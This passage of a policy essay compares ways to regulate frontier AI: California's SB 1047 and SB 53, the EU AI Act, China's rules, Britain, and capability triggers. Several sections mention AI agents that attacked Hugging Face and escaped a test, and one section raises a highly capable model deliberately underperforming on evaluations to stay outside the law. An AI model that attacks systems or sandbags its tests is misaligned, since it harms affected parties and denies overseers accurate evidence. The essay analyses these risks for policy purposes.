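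The text of SB 1047 mostly supports Wiener on reporting. It would have given developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents could include a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or something comparably grave, so OpenAI could still have argued that an attack on one company didn't raise the risk of anything that serious. That argument would have been harder to win than the one about SB 53.

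OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before it disclosed the attack. If those early signs were enough to start the 72-hour clock, the state would also have learned of the problem before the attack on Hugging Face.

Under SB 1047, an outside investigation would have depended less on OpenAI's consent. The company let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine what had happened, but limited them to 18 days of activity between 26 June and 13 July. The groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. Under the bill, annual audits would have begun in 2026, and the auditor would have checked whether OpenAI was following its safety protocol. But the first audit might not have been finished by June, and annual checks can easily miss a failure that develops over a few weeks.

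It is much more doubtful that SB 1047 would have prevented the incident. Its ban on releasing dangerous models would not have applied, because OpenAI hadn't released the models involved. The bill would have required OpenAI to have a working shutdown switch, but someone at the company would still have had to decide to use it. Calvin complains that OpenAI had seen red flags and "continued business as usual". SB 1047 would probably have produced an earlier report and a fuller investigation, and it might have made OpenAI more careful.

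Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level. Newsom's spokesperson replied to critics that the governor had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated". It was, but the September amendments had made updates slower by taking rulemaking power from the Attorney General and leaving changes of scope to the legislature.

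### The vetoed duties return

Newsom signed two more AI laws in early September 2026. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations. Developers can choose whether to have these organisations assess their AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 sets independence standards for AI auditors and creates a state registry for them, due to start in 2029. Legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025, before the state had a transparency law and before any of the incidents.

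On 18 September Newsom told agencies to move faster. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for publishing the criteria that verification organisations must meet, and one of 1 December 2027 for the first stage of work on the auditor rules. He also asked for advice by 16 November on whether the state could feasibly:

- place verification organisations inside the largest developers
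- have them check the documents that companies already file
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models and test it regularly
- add loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones, to the list of reportable events

Newsom's order on AI safety rules for state agencies revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In two years, AI time horizons double about three and a half times at the old rate of once every seven months, or six times at a rate of once every four months.

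The advice went further than the questions asked. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing from training through deployment, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the state would have had to ask a court for an order.

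Two bills introduced on 7 December would put much of this into law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes their main provisions. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess severe threats before they use a model internally, not only before they release it. State-assigned evaluators would oversee the large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) adds that the evaluators would be stationed inside the companies.

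SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, concerns the pace of development. Each month, developers would publish how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and someone independent would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risks and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. SB 1047 contained no comparable limits.

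Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to act quickly. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) describes an order Newsom planned that would let agencies start preparing for AI safety laws before the legislature votes on them. This is the overlapping schedule described in the previous section. If AB 1 becomes law in 2027 on the usual timetable, it will take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 1047's audits would have begun. A federal law that overrides state rules could still stop AB 1.

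### Preparation or delay?

One reading of these events is that starting with transparency worked. California first made companies write down their safety practices, and it is now proposing to have someone check them. In his order, Newsom asks about verifying the frameworks and reports that SB 53 already requires, so inspectors would have documents to check. The Office of Emergency Services, which would get the new emergency powers, has been handling AI incident reports since January. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which both sponsored SB 53, are also sponsoring both new bills.

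SB 53's visible failure may also have helped. Because the law set a threshold, legislators at the August hearing could publicly ask officials why a large AI-run cyberattack fell below it. Without the law, they would have had no such obvious question to ask. Since Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill, the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law.

The other reading is that California went beyond transparency mainly because of the incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack without a legal duty, and outside researchers and journalists supplied much of the remaining information. Newsom's order cites the recent incidents and the industry's calls to slow down as reasons to act, but no finding from an SB 53 filing. The 2024 bill already included mandatory audits and shutdown duties, so legislators had those ideas before the year of disclosure. Some Californians were also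 seeking stronger regulation before the incidents. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure for an independent commission to regulate frontier AI companies.

Congress never passed a transparency law for frontier AI, yet the three bills before it in December 2026 all include a blocking power. This suggests that a legislature can consider a blocking power without first passing a transparency law, as California did. The comparison with California is imperfect, because CSIS found that people drafting federal rules were borrowing from the state laws, and members of Congress had watched the same incidents.

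On the public evidence, the incidents probably created the demand for stronger rules, while SB 53 influenced their content and who would enforce them. SB 813 and AB 1405 may be more useful preparation for a binding law than SB 53, since they will produce certified verifiers and auditing standards that such a law can use. How much California lost by waiting depends on how well SB 1047 would have worked. Careful audits would have given the state two years of experience during a period of very fast progress, but it would have learned much less if companies had treated them as a formality.

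Several kinds of evidence could change this judgment:

- **The confidential risk summaries.** If OpenAI's filings warned officials before July that its agents might escape a test, and officials used the warning when they drafted the new rules, disclosure deserves more of the credit. If the filings contained nothing useful, the case for having started with them is weak.
- **Drafts from before July 2026.** Emails or draft bills might show that Newsom's office was already planning mandatory audits because of what it had learned from SB 53. A plan that first appears in August would point to the incidents.
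- **Other states.** New York and Illinois have similar laws, and most states don't. If those two adopt binding rules sooner than states that were equally interested in AI regulation beforehand, the early laws probably helped.
- **The final text of AB 1.** Sections that fix specific problems officials met while running SB 53 would be a sign of learning. Sections copied from SB 1047 would suggest that the legislature could have written them in 2024.

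## Choosing between one broad law and a series of narrow ones

California has regulated frontier AI through a series of separate laws, whereas each of the three bills in Congress would create a whole system at once, with staggered starting dates. The European Union has the most experience with a broad law that takes effect in stages, and China has the most with a series of narrow rules. Britain promised a frontier AI law in 2024 but has not yet passed one.

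### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. It banned a few uses, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, and set lighter transparency rules for some others. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fit this scheme badly because they have no single use. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on these models during the negotiations.

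The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with a timetable for its different parts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed that timetable, and the table shows the current dates.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
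| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

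The duties on general-purpose models started 28 months before the first high-risk duties, even though the high-risk duties were the main part of the 2021 proposal and the general-purpose duties weren't in it.

The high-risk duties depended on work by many other bodies. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. According to European Parliament Research, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

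The duties on general-purpose models needed much less preparation, because the Commission enforces them itself and companies can follow a code of practice instead of formal standards. The code turns the Act's broad duties into specific commitments. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must decide who oversees its risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The code has less legal force than a formal EU standard, because only a company that meets the standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

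### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the first high-risk duties were due to start. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators failed to reach an expected agreement in late April because they disagreed about the list of regulated products. The final text dates from 8 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

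Besides changing dates, the amendment requires companies only to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure it. It also moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into the EU's separate machinery law.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the high-risk duties. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and companies now have 16 more months to launch stand-alone systems that qualify for this exemption. Frequent updates may end many of these exemptions early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

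In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, so a supporter of strict rules would object to different parts of the Omnibus. But the point about time holds on either view, because the EU will face the same choice again if the remaining standards aren't ready well before December 2027.

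### What the EU can do with its new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit started with only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

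OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company blog post. The Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year by then, so a broad law did not ensure that the authorities heard before the public did.

The EU AI Act let the Commission follow up quickly. It sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders arguing that the strictest duties still depend on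 what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

### China's series of rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has issued a separate rule, usually jointly with other ministries, for each kind of AI service that worried it.

| Subject | First public draft | In force | Reused from earlier rules | Main additions |
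|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | | A register of algorithms, and a right for users to switch off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2022 | January 2023 | The register | Detailed labelling duties and identity checks on users |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | The register and the labels | Detailed duties on training data |
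| Labelling | September 2024 | September 2025 | The labelling duties for synthetic media | Standard labels inside files, and checks by the platforms that distribute them |

The register shows how later rules in a series can reuse parts of earlier ones. The 2022 rule made companies file details of any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. When the CAC regulated synthetic media and then generative AI, it told companies to use the same register, so it didn't have to design a new filing system each time. The labelling rule likewise refers back to the synthetic-media rule and explains how companies must carry out duties they already had.

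The synthetic-media rule is the standard example of a rule that technology overtook. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, notes that the CAC released it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore came out before the rule took effect. Neuillé considers the rule quickly obsolete, including its term "deep synthesis", which hardly anyone uses outside Chinese regulation. The CAC had a replacement for much of it in force by 15 August 2023.

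Calling the rule obsolete overstates the problem, however, because its definition of deep synthesis included software that writes text and answers questions, so it covered chatbots like ChatGPT from the start. It included too little about how companies should train such systems, and the CAC had to add that in another rule within months. But the CAC could keep most of the original rule, including the labelling duties, which became the basis of the 2025 rule.

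### Britain's missing bill

British governments long preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields. The government elected in 2024 promised to add rules for developers of the most advanced models but had not done so a year later, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposed combining the two approaches. Parliament would start with a narrow bill on frontier safety, leave thresholds and test methods to expert bodies, and publish a timetable for later bills so developers would know what to expect. The institute also warned the government not to rush.

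The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it isn't guaranteed access to models before release. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a deployment.

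Ministers have given different reasons for waiting. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*).

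Between those two statements, in October, the government sought some of the powers through a late amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. An AI developer could be covered if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment arrived at the last substantive stage, leaving probably one day for real scrutiny. Smith is a critic of the plan, but reduced scrutiny is a real drawback of waiting for the right bill. After two years of delay, the government sought broad powers with less debate than a modest bill would have had in 2024.

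### Speed and unforeseen systems

A series can produce its first rule sooner, but it may take longer to finish. Suppose a legislature wants n rules and can work on only one bill at a time. A broad law delivers all of them after L months. Narrow laws that take l months each deliver them after l months, 2l months and so on, so the average wait is l(n + 1)/2. The series has the shorter average wait if

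l < 2L/(n + 1)

If one broad law takes 40 months, as the AI Act did, and the legislature wants four rules, passing them one at a time is faster on average as long as each law takes less than 16 months. California's disclosure law took 12. With ten rules, each law would have to take about seven months or less, which few legislatures can manage. A series also lets legislators pass the most urgent rule first, an advantage this average leaves out.

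Neither the EU nor China had planned for ChatGPT, so their responses can be compared directly. China's generative AI rule took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, while the EU's duties on general-purpose models began after 32 months. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they double about once in the first period and four and a half times in the second. The EU was also fortunate that ChatGPT appeared while the AI Act was still being negotiated. After the final vote, adding the chapter on general-purpose models would have required an amendment.

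Broad laws deal better with unexpected events than with new kinds of product. The Commission could question OpenAI about its agents without new legislation because its power to request information doesn't depend on what went wrong. California's incident rule, by contrast, listed specific kinds of harm, and officials concluded that it didn't cover the attack.

### Correcting mistakes and planning ahead

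Both approaches allow corrections, but each has drawbacks. The EU needed eight months and the agreement of Parliament and the member states to pass the Omnibus. The Commission can change some details more quickly on its own, such as the computing threshold for the largest models, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The CAC can simply issue another rule, but the old ones stay in force, so a company with a chatbot may have to read several of them together.

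A broad law may give developers less certainty than they expect, because lawmakers can change deadlines set years ahead. The EU postponed its deadline for high-risk systems to December 2027 less than a week before it was due to take effect. Companies that had gambled on a delay saved money that others had already spent on preparing, so companies may now take the new date less seriously.

The Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk duties once standards and other support were ready, with the current dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan around but don't ensure that the standards will exist by then. Companies in China get no such timetable and usually learn what is coming when a draft appears, four to twelve months before the rule applies. The Tony Blair Institute's published timetable would give a series of narrow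 laws some of the predictability of a broad one, if later governments kept to it.

### Lobbying between stages

A staged law gives its opponents time to weaken the later stages before they begin. When the Act entered into force, the high-risk duties were two years away, and supporters could not yet point to any benefit from them. The Omnibus cites "experience shared by stakeholders" as a reason for softening the duty on staff training. It is hard to know how much lobbying mattered, because the standards were late and companies would have struggled to comply without them. The duties on general-purpose models were not delayed, although they bind some of the world's richest companies. This suggests that unfinished preparation did at least as much as lobbying to make the other duties vulnerable.

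Each rule in a series also gives companies a chance to influence the text. The April 2023 draft of China's generative AI rule required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempts systems not offered to the public. But weakening one rule doesn't automatically reopen the others. By contrast, the EU had to reopen the AI Act, a single broad law, to fix a deadline, and the duties on machinery and staff training also changed.

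### When each approach suits fast change

A broad law is the better choice for powers that stay useful as the technology changes, such as access to models, authority to demand information and a regulator with its own budget. Legislatures that rarely pass AI laws have even more reason to put these powers into one law when they can. *Governing rapid technological change* supports putting effort into the regulator. The 29 European experts it surveyed in 2024 broadly agreed that whether AI regulation lasts will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical detail.

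Narrow rules suit harms that people can already see and describe. The EU's new ban on AI systems that undress people in photographs is an example, and legislators could add it to the Omnibus without waiting for a general review of the Act. A series of narrow laws also suits fast change if the rule-maker can return to the subject within about a year and reuse the same register, definitions and staff instead of creating them again for each law.

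When technology changes quickly, the riskiest choice is to write detailed duties that start on a fixed date and depend on several outside bodies. The EU could have reduced the risk by funding the standards work and the national authorities earlier, or by making one body responsible for both the preparation and the deadline. A narrow law can have the same weakness, and splitting up the AI Act would not have produced the missing standards.

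### What the comparison can't settle

China's speed may have little to do with its choice of narrow rules. The CAC can issue a rule without a parliamentary vote, while a Commission proposal needs a majority in the European Parliament and enough support from the EU's 27 member governments. The CAC might have produced a broad rule almost as quickly.

The two also have different goals for their rules. China's generative AI rule requires content to uphold "core socialist values", so the CAC might consider a rule successful because it suppresses political speech. Outsiders have limited evidence about how well the rules reduce other harms, or about what companies tell officials in private.

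Their power over developers also differs. China mostly regulates domestic companies that need its market and its goodwill. The EU and Britain mostly regulate American companies, which can release a model elsewhere first. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier law, so such a law can't be the only cause of delay, but European regulators have to consider the risk that companies will delay or withhold models, which the CAC largely doesn't have to do.

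Comparing laws within one political system avoids some of these problems. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the AI Act took 40. This supports the view that narrow laws are faster, although the Omnibus had an unusually firm deadline and mostly gave companies more time to comply. A narrow EU law that imposed costly new duties would be a better test.

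## Writing rules that take effect when a condition is met

The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties until technical standards were ready. Legislators can also write a rule that takes effect only when AI systems reach a stated level of ability or cause a stated kind of harm. Such a condition is called a trigger. Legislators who expect dangerous AI next year and those who never expect it can vote for the same trigger if they agree on how to measure the danger, but measuring it has proved to be the hard part.

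### How an if-then commitment works

Most proposed triggers for AI are if-then commitments, which require specified protections to be in place if a model has a specified capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The main example is a model that helps people build chemical or biological weapons.

A developer or regulator starts by describing the capability that would trigger the rule. Karnofsky calls this capability a tripwire. In his example, the model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

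The next step is to test whether the model can help a novice build the weapon. Ideally, novices would try to build it with the model's help, but that is too dangerous. Laboratory exercises with a harmless pathogen are the closest substitute, but they are slow and expensive. Most testers use written questions that are much easier than the real task. If a model does badly on those, it probably can't guide a weapon builder. A good score is much weaker evidence that it can, because the model may have memorised similar questions or may know the theory without being able to help in a laboratory.

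The commitment then requires protections for any model past the tripwire. Even determined users must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from it, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights.

A developer that can't provide these protections may not release the model, or even store it. In practice it would have to pause earlier, when tests showed a model getting close, because the weights exist as soon as training has produced the capability. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the protections become mandatory before the model reaches the tripwire. The buffer has to cover the gap between tests and the time needed to install the protections:

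buffer in doublings = (months between tests + months to install protections) ÷ doubling time

Suppose the danger begins when a model can do software tasks that take a person four work weeks, and the developer tests every three months and needs six months to put protections in place. The trigger then has to come nine months before the danger. If time horizons double every four months, the trigger should be set at about 0.8 of a work week. If they double every seven months, it should be set at about 1.6 weeks. METR's latest measurement is about one week, so a model would already have passed the first trigger but not the second. Allowing for a 2.3-fold error in the measurement would lower both triggers to less than one week.

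Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments mainly for harms that come from a few large catastrophes and considers them a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. He also warns that voluntary commitments alone probably won't keep the risks low.

### Putting triggers into law

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) proposed policies that start automatically when AI reaches certain milestones. Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed. Until the regulations were complete, companies would make if-then commitments to fill the gap.

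When progress slows, it makes sense to relax only some duties automatically. A slowdown doesn't make an existing model less dangerous, so the protections around it should stay. But the frequency of testing could follow the pace of progress. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, a developer could test every six months instead of every three, with the same amount of progress between tests.

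Legislators also have to decide who writes the conditions. Transformer described three options in 2024: companies write and enforce their own, governments require companies to write and follow their own, or governments write them. It preferred the second, which SB 1047 would have used, because companies under competitive pressure ignore voluntary promises but nobody yet knew enough to set the details in law. A weakness of this option is that a company allowed to rewrite its commitments can thereby change its legal duty.

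### Five things a trigger can measure

| Trigger | What it measures | How a company could game it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of operations used in training | Stay just under the limit, or get more out of each operation | Better methods produce the same capability with less computing |
| Test results | How well a model does chosen tasks | Train the model for the test, or make it underperform | Models master the old tasks, and new dangers need new tests |
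| Incidents | Failures that somebody notices and reports | Look for failures less carefully, or classify them as minor | New kinds of failure fall outside the definition |
| Share of AI research done by AI | How far a developer relies on its own models to improve them | Choose a convenient definition of "share" | The share approaches 100% while research keeps speeding up |
| An official's finding | The judgment of a person with access to the evidence | Withhold evidence, or lobby the official's superiors | Officials' expertise falls behind the technology |

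Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, which is an advantage over waiting for test results or incidents. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and having a way to update the threshold.

Compute is a much weaker guide to the danger itself. Biden's order set a second threshold, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Tech Policy Press' *Why context not compute is the key to AI governance* argues that a small system in a sensitive field may do more harm than a large one in a laboratory, and that developers might move training to countries with laxer rules. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* expresses doubt that such thresholds will stay useful for long.

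The pace of improvement in training algorithms supports that doubt. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimate that these algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, three years after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, developers could match its capabilities with about 6 × 10²⁴, a sixteenth as many. The new model would fall far below the threshold.

A training threshold also leaves out the computing power used to run a model. Suppose a model breaks into a computer system in 1% of its attempts, and the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. If the attacker pays for 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real attempts tend to fail for similar reasons. But the model's training compute stays the same however many attempts the attacker buys. Legislators can't easily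 add this computing to the threshold, because customers do most of it after release.

The same effect distorts test results, since an evaluator who allowed one attempt would record a success rate of 1%. Because tests can't reliably rule out a capability, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want large safety margins. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

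Incident triggers need the fewest assumptions about future dangers, but they take effect latest. They also depend heavily on the definition of an incident, as California's experience with the attack on Hugging Face shows.

AI's share of research work is easy to misread. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models were writing a "large majority" of the company's production code by August, although Anthropic did not think its research was going twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the old rate.

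Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how both figures could be right. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power each used to add one unit of progress a year. If computing power still adds one, algorithms have to add three to double the total from two to four. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If output grows with the square root of labour and the square root of experiments, tripling output without more experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas run out. A law triggered by "twice as fast" could therefore take effect at very different times unless it specified what had to double.

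If a rule takes effect when an official makes a finding, nobody has to choose one number in advance. The official can weigh a test result against an incident or a whistleblower's report. But companies can't easily predict the decision, and a government that wants no regulation can ensure that no official ever makes the finding.

### Governance misspecification

Legislators who regulate "models above 10²⁶ operations" use the number as a proxy for danger. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on LawAI's website, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. Such a rule may cover too little, too much, or both.

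In 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then built missiles that would leave their orbital path before completing a full circuit, so they were never legally "in orbit". Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when it defined driverless cars so broadly that its law covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal and replace the law.

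American export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the government defined a supercomputer in 1991 as one that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the limit in 1994, 1996 and 1999, then three times in 2000, bringing it to 85,000 million, 436 times the original. By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work. The government needed to measure something else, but it kept the same measure until 2006.

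### Drafting a trigger for third-party testing

Suppose a legislature writes this rule: "A developer must have a model tested by an accredited independent evaluator before release if training used more than 10²⁶ operations."

If legislators set the threshold at 10²⁷ instead, they could be somewhat more certain that it covers only the most advanced models. But if the computing power used for the largest models grows 4.2-fold a year, those models would reach the higher threshold about 19 months after the lower one, and the law would require no tests during those months.

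A threshold of 10²⁴ would instead cover more models than evaluators could test. If accredited evaluators can finish 20 assessments a year and the law covers 200 new models a year, each year's models would take ten years to test. The government would have to hold up many harmless products or let developers release models untested, perhaps including the few dangerous ones.

A well-chosen threshold wouldn't help if the rule measured the wrong thing. No workable compute threshold would cover a small model that became dangerous through better algorithms or longer reasoning. Making a rule take effect at release is also a mistake, because OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face.

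A better version might have five parts:

1. **Purpose.** The law's purpose is to have independent evaluators examine models that could cause mass casualties or severe cyberattacks before anyone relies on them, inside or outside the company.
2. **Filter.** Developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year must run the agency's screening tests on every new frontier model before they use it internally.
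3. **Trigger.** Independent testing becomes mandatory if a model exceeds a threshold on those tests, causes a listed incident, or is the subject of an official's published finding that it may be dangerous.
4. **Fallback date.** From 1 April 2028, every model that passes through the filter needs independent testing, whatever the screening tests show.
5. **Updating.** The agency reviews the rule every six months. It may change the tests, the thresholds and the quantities they measure, but not the fallback date.

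A fallback date reduces what a company can gain by disputing the tests, because the duty starts at the trigger or on the fixed date, whichever comes first. Without that date, the company could postpone the duty for as long as it could keep the dispute going.

The overlapping schedule described earlier would finish its first independent assessment in April 2028. A government that started preparing only after the vote would miss that date. The date can also arrive before the evaluators are ready, as the EU's did before its standards were ready, so the legislature has to fund the evaluators' work when it passes the law.

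Export controls on AI chips are a useful precedent for delegated updating. After the Commerce Department restricted advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned two of its products to fall within the limits and sold them in China. In October 2023, the department announced a rule covering the redesigned chips, waived the usual 30-day wait and put the rule into force within a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." In practice, the correction came about a year after the original rule, which is still faster than most legislatures could manage.

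The other repairs are less reliable. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends purpose clauses and regular reviews, but it concedes that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. A six-month review will help only if someone at the agency has the time and authority to conclude that the trigger is wrong.

### Leicht's two objections

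Leicht thinks conditional laws are elegant in theory but work badly in practice. He argues first that measurement is too weak to support them. A vague condition, such as an expert panel's judgment, leaves companies unsure when the law will apply, but companies could manipulate a precise one, such as a benchmark score. They could train directly for the test or, worse, have a highly capable model deliberately underperform to stay outside the law.

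A rule is harder to evade if incidents and whistleblower reports can trigger it as well as test results, because manipulating a test is then not enough. It also helps if the agency runs some of the tests itself. The right threshold depends on what happens when the rule is triggered. If the rule only requires independent testing, a false alarm wastes some money and time, so the threshold can be low enough to catch most models that underperform on purpose. A false alarm that stops a company's research is very expensive, and no current test is good enough to justify doing that automatically.

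Shifting the burden of proof to developers would also make the trigger less dependent on a single score. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay within acceptable limits. They note that such a case is easier to make when a system's capabilities are limited. A developer of a weak model could therefore satisfy the regulator fairly easily, even if legislators disagreed about how advanced AI would become.

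Leicht's other objection is political. Lawmakers want credit for solving a problem that voters care about, and a dormant law has no effect for some time and may never have any. He thinks such laws suit subjects that attract little public attention, and AI is no longer one of them.

A legislature can address this by attaching the dormant rule to duties that start immediately. Under the five-part rule, the screening tests would begin as soon as the agency published them, and the fallback date would give the bill's sponsors something definite to announce. Karnofsky's primer also describes the conditional form as a possible compromise between people who disagree about how soon the danger will come, so a conditional rule may attract votes that an immediate one would lose.

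The objection has also become weaker since July 2025, because several plausible conditions are now close to being met or already have been. A lawmaker who votes for a trigger that will probably take effect within the year doesn't have to wait long for the credit. But if most members already expect the condition to hold by the time the law takes effect, the legislature may not need a trigger, since a fixed date would achieve the same result and give companies less to dispute.

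### What happened to Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined capability levels, set out the protections each one required, and promised to pause development if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. GovAI adds that safety frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

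On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred responding flexibly over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* says Anthropic also admitted that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

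Karnofsky foresaw the trouble with competitors and, in the 2024 primer, suggested an escape clause that would release a company from its commitments if a rival outside the system was close to building more capable models. Anthropic went further by turning the pause into a recommendation for the whole industry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises from any company were worthless. Critics also dispute whether advocates' work on company commitments took effort away from passing laws.

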